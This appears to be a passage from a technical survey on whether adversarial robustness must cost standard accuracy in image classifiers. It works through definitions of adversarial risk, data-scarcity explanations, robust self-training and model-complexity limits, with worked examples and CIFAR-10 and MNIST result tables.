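This depends on who the reference labeller is. For the Bayes classifier, an input whose weak features all shift by 0.06 has changed class. For someone who looks only at x₁, it hasn't. With that person as the labeller, the rule that uses the sign of x₁ has no adversarial risk and a standard error of 5%, while the Bayes classifier has an adversarial risk of about 94% and a standard error of 0.05%, so the trade-off returns at its original size. Choosing this labeller is also the more natural reading of the example, since Tsipras and colleagues suggest that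 people ignore the brittle features networks use. The stripes example is a better case for redefining risk, because its labels have no noise and it's hard to see what labeller would overlook the stripes.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. The averaging rule's standard error is only 0.08 percentage points higher than the Bayes classifier's, but its adversarial risk is about 95%. When x₁ is positive and the average is slightly below zero, the Bayes classifier still labels the point "positive" and the averaging rule doesn't, so an attacker only has to move the average into that narrow band. Similarly, a classifier that puts every stripe edge a hundredth of a stripe too far right has a standard error of about 1%, but an attacker can move nearly every point into a mislabelled sliver. Its error-region risk is 100% and its risk under the reference labeller is about 99%.

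So these definitions remove the conflict only for the exact optimum, and a small loss of accuracy can mean a total loss of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues proved a general version of this for uniformly random strings of n bits. Whatever the task, if a classifier has an error of 1%, changing about 1.17√n bits (117 out of 10,000, for example) raises its error-region risk to 50%. They point out that such results don't cover distributions that generate images.

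### When is the Bayes classifier optimal for both risks?

Suggala and colleagues generalise the pattern in the table in their Theorem 1. If the reference labeller g is a Bayes classifier and the learner may choose any function f, then every minimiser of R_std + λR_adv is a Bayes classifier, for every λ ≥ 0. Choosing f = g gives the lowest possible standard error and an adversarial risk of zero, because f can never disagree with g. Any other minimiser must match that total, so it must also have the lowest standard error. They prove the same for the logistic loss if the probability of each label stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

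The theorem assumes that the labeller is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible use of the input. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out both a conflict between the two goals and a more accurate but less robust optimum. Suggala and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that people usually supply the labels. They also acknowledge that if the labeller is not Bayes-optimal, the standard error favours the Bayes classifier and the adversarial risk favours the labeller, with λ setting the balance. The strong-feature labeller above is such a case. On CIFAR-10, a network could in principle use faint statistical cues that predict the recorded labels but that people can't see, and the relabelling experiments suggest that such cues exist.

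Suggala and colleagues also identified a margin condition under which the usual definition is harmless. If the Bayes classifier's prediction almost never changes within ε of an input, that classifier also minimises the usual adversarial training objective.

They illustrate the condition with two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Labels are 70% positive in the right-hand square and 30% positive in the left-hand one. A vertical boundary midway between the squares has a margin of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples. For budgets up to 1, the standard error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, and for larger budgets it could rise. The condition is weaker than the r-separation that Yang and colleagues measured. Both labels occur throughout each square, so differently labelled points can be arbitrarily close together, yet robustness doesn't reduce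 accuracy. A trade-off therefore requires the *most probable* label to change within the attacker's reach, and uncertain labels alone are not enough.

By Theorem 4, if no Bayes classifier meets the margin condition, a conflict appears once λ is large enough. The usual robust error corresponds to λ = 1, which may not be large enough. For example, when the stripes are ten times as wide as ε, the Bayes classifier fails the condition near every edge but still has the lowest robust error. Once λ exceeds 1, moving each edge by ε lowers the objective, because it turns some boundary errors into standard errors, which then carry less weight. So the margin condition is sufficient to avoid a conflict under the usual objective, but not necessary.

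Adversarial training is still needed. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose standard error is within 2 points of the optimum but whose adversarial risk, under their own definition, is at least 95%. Several Bayes classifiers exist when the data fill only a few of many dimensions, and Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the ordinary loss is likely to find one with a risk that high. These Bayes classifiers all have the same standard accuracy, so training has to target robustness separately.

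### SCORE: a complaint about the loss

A later proposal applies the same idea to the probabilities that a network outputs. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write p(y|x) for the true probability of each label and q(y|x) for the network's estimate. The usual robust loss is, in effect,

E[ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ].

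The standard definition of adversarial risk compares the network's output at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x, so it favours giving the same output throughout the perturbation budget, a property called invariance. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for one image and 70% for a blurrier one within the budget. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities incurs a loss of about 0.12 on the first image, because its 70% for the blurrier image is compared with 90%. Outputting 90% for both images would avoid this loss but would be wrong for the second. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise this risk, even with unlimited data.

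Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, changes one symbol:

E[ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ].

Adversarial risk can be defined in terms of equivariance, meaning that the model's output should follow the true probabilities as the image changes. The loss is then zero when the model's probabilities q equal the true probabilities p, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

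Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on photographs, because that requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these changes, but the estimates were too noisy. They then replaced the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from p(y|x′) to q(y|x′) is at most the distance from p(y|x′) to p(y|x) plus the distance from p(y|x) to q(y|x′). Taking the worst case for each image and averaging gives

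|R_usual − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_usual + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. C depends only on the data. Reducing the usual loss therefore pushes down an upper bound on SCORE, but once it falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE did start to rise at around that point. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why long adversarial training overfits, without claiming that it settles the matter.

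Training with plain distances worked poorly, so the practical method uses the squared error between the probabilities. The CIFAR-10 results below compare TRADES using the original KL penalty with TRADES using squared error, both under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and data | KL, standard / robust | Squared error, standard / robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, no extra data | 81.47% / 49.14% | 83.75% / 49.57% |
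| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million synthetic images | 85.97% / 60.73% | 88.10% / 61.51% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 1 million synthetic images | 86.94% / 63.58% | 88.57% / 63.74% |

Standard accuracy rises by about 2 points in each row, and robust accuracy does not fall. In the two lower rows, the squared-error networks also trained for half as many passes through the data. But the change of loss may not explain the whole gain, because the penalty's weight β also matters. With squared error and β = 6, the WideResNet-28-10 had 86.64% standard and 60.78% robust accuracy, only slightly better than the KL result. The table uses β = 4, and with β = 3 the network reached 88.60% standard and 60.89% robust accuracy. That standard accuracy is still well below the 95% of an ordinary network. Pang and colleagues say that an "empirical trade-off still exists" and attribute it to limited training data.

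The redefinition also leaves the test unchanged. To measure robust accuracy, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is the same for every allowed perturbation of an image, although the probabilities may vary. Under this assumption, corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk and the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues holds, so the Bayes classifier was already optimal under the usual count of errors. SCORE corrects a mismatch between that count and the loss used in training. This supports the claim that current methods fall short of what is possible, but whether real images satisfy the assumption is a separate empirical question.

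### Can an allowed perturbation change the true class?

The answer can depend on the definition for handwritten digits at the larger perturbation budgets in use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for "invariance-based adversarial examples", perturbations that change the true class without changing the classifier's answer. For each MNIST test digit, their automated attack slightly rotates and shifts training digits of other classes and picks the closest match. It then moves the test digit towards that match as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

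Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| ℓ∞ budget | Automated attack | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For every unaltered digit, at least 90% of the people gave the same label. These results also weaken the argument from distances. MNIST's classes are far enough apart to pass the separation test even at a budget of 0.3, yet a change of that size turned about a fifth of the digits into a different digit. The altered digits may be too unusual ever to appear in MNIST, in which case its classes could still be separated, but people can read them.

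A network that is robust in the usual sense must get these digits wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested one mathematically guaranteed at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the guarantee, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, they matched on 12%. Ordinary networks did better. When an attack at 0.3 had changed the label people gave, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

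Such a network can still score well on the test set, because the set contains no digits of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues argue that MNIST has "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8 or a 3. One example is the number of bright pixels, which predicts 8s fairly well. This is almost the reverse of the weak-feature construction, because here the misleading feature is the one that withstands the attack.

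A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the images. With it, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

The budgets on CIFAR-10 are much smaller than those on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool human labellers on CIFAR-10 images and that changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another, but both are at least three times the usual 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so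 it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The people then labelled the unmodified versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label and the image seemed to show an object of another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

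| Estimated accuracy under attack | All images | Without the 727 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

If these judgements are right, about 7% of the test set becomes unrecognisable or misleading at the standard budget, and the benchmark marks a network wrong on them for answering as a person would. But these images explain only part of the network's robust error. When they are removed, the network still trails the people by 17 points, the same gap as before.

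The human figures are rough. The three people were all members of the research team, and they labelled only the images that the network had misclassified. The estimates count the other 7,371 as correct. On the images they did label, the 90.46% implies an average accuracy of about 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions, so the people must have mislabelled more than a tenth of those as well, and some of the 727 may have been unclear before any attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

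The 90% figure is also not a mathematical ceiling, even though the same paper's scaling laws level off near it. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images, and it classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, with almost the same limit on perturbation size. Under the usual definition, a prediction is correct if it matches the original label, even after the picture has changed, so a network that has memorised the images can score perfectly.

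Invalid images could also lower standard accuracy directly. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step attack used in training turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network to label this image a horse, which might make it more likely to mislabel real dogs. The researchers suggest removing such images from training too, but they give only preliminary examples and don't measure how much accuracy this would recover.

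### Can anyone compute a risk that needs the true labels?

The main objection to error-region risk is that it is hard to evaluate in practice. Corrupted-instance risk needs one label per image, which the dataset supplies. Error-region risk needs the true label of every image the attacker could produce, and no dataset contains those. Gourdeau and colleagues, who favour error-region risk, describe how the difficulty depends on the type of input. If inputs are strings of bits, a learner that can ask for the label of any string can check them all. If inputs are lists of rational numbers, the learner can confirm an error by finding one, but no procedure can always confirm that there is none. For real numbers, they find it unclear how to evaluate either kind of risk. Zhang and Sun also consider it harder to handle correctness on every image within the attacker's budget than consistency around a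 correctly labelled image, especially when the true labels are uncertain.

Under the error-region definition, the data may not determine whether a classifier is robust. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the label equals either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are always the same in the data, so both rules fit every sample and have perfect standard accuracy. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree. Any classifier the learner picks therefore has an error-region risk of at least 50% under one of the two rules, no matter how much data the learner has. This problem doesn't arise here under the usual definition, but every classifier then counts as vulnerable, because flipping both bits produces an input of the other class.

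Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk and computing it are separate tasks. On this view, error-region risk is what matters, and the usual robust error approximates it well when perturbations are too small to change the true class. Gourdeau and colleagues add that strong assumptions, such as a large margin or a limit on how fast a function can change, can make the exact risk computable. Suggala and colleagues propose querying the reference labeller during training, or replacing it with a "teacher" network trained on a large amount of related data. But a network trained with a teacher would inherit the teacher's errors, so the problem of the imperfect labeller would return.

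The usual definition is still dominant. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the exact-in-the-ball version is much less studied. As a compromise for benchmarks, Bartoldson and colleagues suggest keeping the usual definition but dropping the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. This needs human labels only for the attacked images, but those images came from attacks on one network. Attacks on another network would produce different images, which people would also have to label.

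## Can the trade-off come only from too little data?

Robust training can lower standard accuracy even when a single classifier has both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Training uses only a sample of the data, and many functions fit that sample equally well. Robust training also requires the correct answer on every perturbed version of each example. The best classifier meets this requirement, but so do many others, and training may find one that is less accurate on new inputs than an ordinary network. If this explains the drop in accuracy on images, the drop should shrink as training sets grow.

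The early CIFAR-10 figures fit this account, since the adversarially trained network made no errors on its training images, even under attack.

### A staircase that takes more examples to learn

Raghunathan and colleagues built a small regression problem in 2019 in which the trade-off comes only from too little data. The input x is a number, and the output is x rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so a graph of the true function looks like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are exact whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The attacker can move an input among a whole number and the two points ε away from it. This never changes the rounded value, so the staircase is the best predictor both with and without an attacker.

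The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on bending. With 40 examples, ordinary training produces a nearly straight line. The line is about right at every whole number, including those missing from the sample, and is off by about ε at the rare inputs in between. Robust training has to make the curve level around each whole number in the sample, so the curve bends a lot and is far off at the steps missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, no step is missing, and robust training gives the lower standard error because it also gets the rare inputs right.

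Poor optimisation can't explain the result, because the training problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Raghunathan and colleagues also chose the best penalty weight for each method at each sample size.

Whether robust training hurts accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the true function. With a flat line instead of the staircase, robust training had the lower standard error at every sample size, because requiring the same answer at neighbouring points averages out some of the noise. Robust training hurts accuracy in the staircase problem because the robust function is much more complicated than a fragile one that is almost as accurate.

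They concluded that more data should eliminate the trade-off because the gap narrowed on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. This extrapolates beyond the full 50,000 training images, and the perturbation budgets were only 1/255 to 4/255.

### How a correct example can make predictions worse

The staircase shows that the effect exists, and a simpler problem lets us calculate its source. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses noiseless linear regression with too few examples to determine all the weights. Many choices of weights then fit the data exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length. This is a simple stand-in for large neural networks, which also fit their training data almost perfectly.

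Here is their three-dimensional example with specific numbers. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₃. The coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0, and x₁ has variance 1 while x₂ has variance 10. The attacker may add t × (1, 1, −1) to an input, for any t between −1 and 1. This never changes y, because x₃ falls by as much as x₁ rises. The training set has a single example, (0, 0, 1), with the label 1.

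1. To fit this example, the third weight must be 1. The shortest solution is (0, 0, 1). It ignores x₁, so its standard error (the average squared error) is the variance of x₁, which is 1.
2. Now add the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest way to achieve this is to split the total equally, giving (½, ½, 1).
3. Predictions are now wrong by ½(x₂ − x₁). The standard error is ¼ × (10 + 1) = 2.75.

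The attacker can no longer change the prediction, so the robust error is also 2.75, down from 3.60 without the added example. Robust training has therefore lowered the robust error but nearly tripled the standard error, even though the true rule has zero standard error and zero robust error.

The added example moved the first weight closer to its true value, but it also moved the second weight away from zero, where it belonged. Since x₂ varies so much, errors in its weight are ten times as costly. If the true weights on x₁ and x₂ are θ₁ and θ₂, with a positive sum, and the variances are λ₁ and λ₂, the added example raises the standard error exactly when

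λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

Here that means 10 > 3. If both variances were 1, the condition would fail and the same example would halve the standard error.

The paper's general theorem splits the change in standard error into a decrease, from the directions that the added examples determine, and a possible increase from other directions. In this case the decrease is 2.75 and the increase is 4.5. Raghunathan and colleagues also list conditions under which added examples never increase standard error. One is that the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Another is that the examples together determine every weight, which is why enough data removes the trade-off.

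### Robust self-training

In the example, the learner splits the weight equally between x₁ and x₂ because it takes no account of how much each one varies. Unlabelled inputs contain that information. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, makes use of them:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled data.
2. Let this network label a large set of unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
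3. Train a robust network on both sets, with a loss that combines ordinary and worst-case errors.

In the linear version, the learner considers only weights that fit the labelled data and leave the attacker no influence. It then picks the ones whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the first two weights must still sum to 1, but the learner now minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂², which gives θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11.

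| Method | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Perturbed example added | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this setting the standard error of robust self-training never exceeds the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The method moves the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, where distance is the average squared difference between predictions. Because the true weights also satisfy these constraints, the move can't increase the model's distance from them, which is its standard error. The proof assumes a noiseless linear rule, unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that never change the true output.

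For CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10s. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
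| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency training, no pseudo-labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. Combining it with robust self-training recovered 4.5 of those points and raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The pseudo-labels were essential to this. Consistency training, which only trains the model to make stable predictions on the unlabelled images, left standard accuracy slightly below that of TRADES.

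Unlabelled images also help ordinary networks, so the remaining loss is a little larger than it looks. Ordinary self-training reaches 96.4% accuracy, 4.6 points above the best robust network in the table. The robust accuracy figures might also be lower under AutoAttack.

At smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training on labelled images alone. A smaller network had 94.6% standard accuracy after ordinary training. At a budget of 2/255, it had 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. Robust accuracy was 77.9% after adversarial training and 83.5% after robust self-training. At 1/255, the two methods gave standard accuracies of 94.2% and 95.6%, respectively. Raghunathan and colleagues don't report ordinary self-training for this network, so the extra unlabelled images may explain some or all of the lead over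 ordinary training.

### Results in which more data widens the gap

Other experiments seem to show the opposite pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Adversarial training gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training on small samples, most clearly on MNIST, but lower standard accuracy on large ones. The researchers explain the gain as a form of data augmentation, in which perturbed copies make up for missing examples, and take the loss as support for their theory that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict.

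The MNIST result is in dispute. On the full training set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured 97.4% standard accuracy after adversarial training and 99.3% after ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues replied in 2019 that the adversarially trained network had not converged. A different random initialisation made training converge faster, with no loss of standard accuracy at the same level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the two groups may have measured different parts of the same curve relating the accuracy gap to training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues also found robust networks slightly more accurate when they cut the training set to 100 images, a five-hundredth of its size. As the training set grows, the gap could start slightly negative, widen, and then narrow once there is enough data.

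Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in a simple model, the generalization gap can widen and then narrow as the training set grows. Each feature is normally distributed, with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear, with weights between −1 and 1, and the loss is minus the score for the correct class. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε.

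Training then comes down to the average of each feature over the sample, after flipping the signs of examples from the negative class. Ordinary training gives a feature a weight of 1 if this average is positive and −1 if it is negative. An attacker can take ε off the size of the average, so robust training gives the feature a weight only if the average is larger than ε in size. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the gap in expected test loss per feature is:

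| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With one example, both classifiers do little better than guessing. As examples accumulate, the ordinary classifier soon learns the sign of the feature, but the robust one can't use the feature until the feature's average is reliably above ε. If ε is less than μ, this eventually happens and the gap closes. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing while the number of examples is below 2(σ/μ)² ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)), which is about 18 for ε = 0.9. This threshold grows without limit as ε approaches μ. If ε is greater than μ, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a fixed value.

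They conclude that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training frameworks". Their theorem doesn't support this when ε is below μ, because the gap then goes to zero as the amount of data grows. When ε is above μ, the attacker can cancel the whole average signal in the feature, so the conflict comes from the distribution and more data only makes it easier to see. Such a feature resembles the weak features in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. If features have different means, the gap that remains with unlimited data comes only from those whose means are no larger than ε.

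Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, ask a sharper question about the same model: can more data make the robust classifier itself worse on ordinary inputs? When all features have the same mean and spread, their theorem gives three regimes:

- For ε below some fraction of μ, more data always lowers the standard loss.
- For ε between a larger fraction of μ and μ itself, the loss falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.
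- For ε of μ or more, the loss keeps rising after some number of examples.

The double descent in this theorem comes from a mistake in a formula that both papers use. When a feature's average is smaller than ε, the formula gives it a full-sized weight of the wrong sign, though a weight of zero is better. With an average of 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, a weight of zero has a worst-case loss of 0, while the formula's weight of −1 has a worst-case loss of 1.5. Correcting this halves the gaps that Chen and colleagues report but leaves their pattern unchanged (the table above uses the corrected weights). It also removes the middle regime that Min and colleagues describe, so more data always helps when ε is below μ. When ε is above μ, more data still eventually raises the loss.

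Double descent does appear in their simulations that count errors instead of using the formula. With a single feature and μ = σ = 1, the robust classifier's standard error fell with more data for ε up to 0.5, apart from the first few examples. It rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1, and kept rising for larger ε. For support vector machines with two features, each with a mean of 1, the error switched from falling to rising with more data at an ε between 0.5 and 0.7. More data can therefore raise standard error even when ε is somewhat smaller than the mean.

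Min and colleagues also prove that more data can increase the number of errors. In their problem, points come in pairs, with a positive one at height μ and a negative one directly below it at −μ. The classifier sets the height of its boundary separately for each pair. For pairs it has not seen, the boundary stays at zero, which classifies both points correctly. When a positive point is in the training set, the robust classifier lowers the boundary until that point is safe from attack. If ε is greater than 2μ, this puts the boundary below the negative point, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Every new pair in the training set therefore adds an error. If ε is less than 2μ, there are no errors at any sample size.

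In this problem, therefore, more data hurts only if the attacker can move a point all the way to its counterpart in the other class. The distances between CIFAR-10 classes don't suggest that an attacker can do this at 8/255, but, as with r-separation, they were measured only on the collected images.

### How far robust networks fell short on new images

A shortage of data should produce a large generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on test images. Yang and colleagues measured this gap in 2020 for several training methods. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a gap of 6.2 points in standard accuracy. The gap was about 14 to 16 points in standard accuracy and 36 to 50 points in robust accuracy for adversarial training, TRADES and a version of robust self-training that used only labelled images.

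They then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each training step and usually reduces overfitting. Each cell in the table gives the result without dropout, then with it. The budget is 0.031, and the attack is ten-step PGD.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Standard gap, points | Robust accuracy | Robust gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 16.3 → 14.5 | 43.5% → 43.1% | 49.9 → 44.1 |
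| Robust self-training, labelled images only | 83.9% → 85.5% | 15.9 → 14.0 | 41.8% → 40.2% | 43.5 → 33.1 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 14.2 → 12.6 | 46.6% → 49.0% | 47.7 → 35.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% → 84.7% | 14.5 → 11.9 | 48.6% → 52.3% | 42.7 → 26.5 |

Dropout narrowed every gap between training and test accuracy, but mostly because the networks fitted the training images less well. For TRADES with β = 6, the gap in robust accuracy shrank by 16 points. Less than 4 of those points came from higher robust accuracy on the test images, and the rest came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. For the first two methods, robust accuracy on the test images fell slightly.

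Dropout helped more on SVHN, where it raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in robust accuracy fell from 33 points to 8. The amount of data had not changed, so part of the shortfall came from the training method.

These results date from when most robust networks were trained on 50,000 images. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images have since reached about 94% standard accuracy and 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

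### How much data could robustness require?

The December 2024 theorem by Prach and Lampert implies that there is no general limit on how much data robustness can require. A smaller version of their example also shows how too little data can cause a trade-off.

Take three strong features, each +1 or −1, which have eight equally likely combinations. An arbitrary list assigns a label to each combination. A weak feature equals the label times a tiny number δ, and the attacker has a budget of 2δ, just enough to reverse it. Suppose the training set contains six of the eight combinations. The learner can memorise those six and label them robustly, but it has two options for the others:

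- It can follow the weak feature. Standard accuracy is then 100%, and robust accuracy is 75%, because the attacker always succeeds on the two unseen combinations.
- It can ignore the weak feature and guess. Standard and robust accuracy are then both 87.5% on average.

Being more robust lowers standard accuracy by 12.5 points. Once the training set contains all eight combinations, the learner can memorise them and reach 100% on both standard and robust accuracy.

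The full construction for 50,000 training examples has 22 strong features. In it, the first option gives 100% standard accuracy and at most 1.2% robust accuracy, and the second gives at most 50.6% on both. Reaching an average robust accuracy of 99% would take about 16 million examples, and each additional strong feature would double that number. Robust self-training would reduce the number of labels needed, because the weak feature supplies perfect pseudo-labels, but the learner would still need just as many inputs.

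To see how real images compare, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured certified robust accuracy, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. This bound rose by about 5 points each time they doubled the number of images. They kept total computation fixed by training for more passes on the smaller subsets. More computation on the same images helped much less.

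With all 50,000 images, one of their networks had 93% certified robust accuracy on the training set and 62% on the test set. At 5 points per doubling of the data, reaching 90% on the test set would take about 2.4 million images. The real number is probably higher, because the gains must level off as accuracy approaches 100%, as they did on MNIST. When Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images, accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size.

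They also estimated how many training images a nearest-neighbour classifier would need, based on how quickly the distance to the closest training image falls as the training set grows. The training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical CIFAR-10 image to have a neighbour at an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Neural networks clearly learn much more from each image, so the figure reflects the limits of nearest-neighbour methods more than the difficulty of robustness.

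## Do the model class and the training method cause the loss?

Adversarial training can fail to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists and data is plentiful. The classifier may be too complicated for the model class to represent, or the training method may produce a different one even though the model class can represent it.

### Accurate or robust, but not both

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly. It proposes that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than one that is only accurate. Other researchers had suggested that training fails to find robust classifiers because robust learning needs more data or more computation.

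In Nakkiran's first example, the label is +1 or −1, and each input is a list of numbers, each of which is also +1 or −1. Each number independently equals the label with probability 0.51. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.5.

With 40,000 numbers, the plain sum has a mean of 800 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 per number mostly cancels out and leaves accuracy above 99.99%. But an attacker can push all the numbers the same way, which moves the sum by 20,000. A linear classifier that uses fewer numbers is less fragile but barely better than guessing. A nonlinear classifier can round each number to +1 or −1 before adding them, which undoes any allowed change.

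| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number | 51% | 51% |
| Sum of 9 numbers | 52.5% | 10.0% |
| Sum of all 40,000 | 99.997% | 0% |
| Sum of all 40,000 after rounding | 99.997% | 99.997% |

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

R_rob + (R_std)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ depends only on the budget. Suppose the classifier adds up k of the numbers.

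1. Under attack, the sum keeps the right sign only if more than three-quarters of the k numbers match the label. On average 51% do. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values strays from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−0.115k).
2. Without an attack, the classifier is wrong whenever all k numbers mismatch the label, so its standard error is at least 0.49^k.
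3. If γ is about 0.16, then 0.49^(γk) equals e^(−0.115k). Robust accuracy is therefore at most (R_std)^γ.

(Nakkiran gives the mean of each number times the label as 0.01. It is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, which these figures use.)

A classifier of this kind with 1% standard error has at most 48% robust accuracy. The true limit is far lower, because the second step counts only a tiny share of the errors. Reaching 1% standard error takes about 13,500 numbers, and robust accuracy is then practically zero. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that robust error stays above a constant, which is about 11% at this budget.

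The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues follow normal distributions, so a shifted value looks like any other value. Here, though, a value of 0.5 can only come from an attack, and rounding corrects it. The example therefore shows a limit of linear classifiers that even a neural network with one hidden layer would not have.

The loss in Nakkiran's second example is harder to avoid. The setup is almost the same as in Prach and Lampert's later proof about data. The label can be predicted from an easy but fragile feature or by applying an arbitrary rule g, in this case to a string of n bits. Once an attacker erases the fragile feature, the classifier has to compute g. For some rules, no program can do noticeably better than guessing unless its running time grows exponentially with n. A perfectly robust classifier exists for these rules, but any fast classifier has a robust error close to 50%.

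### How large a robust network may have to be

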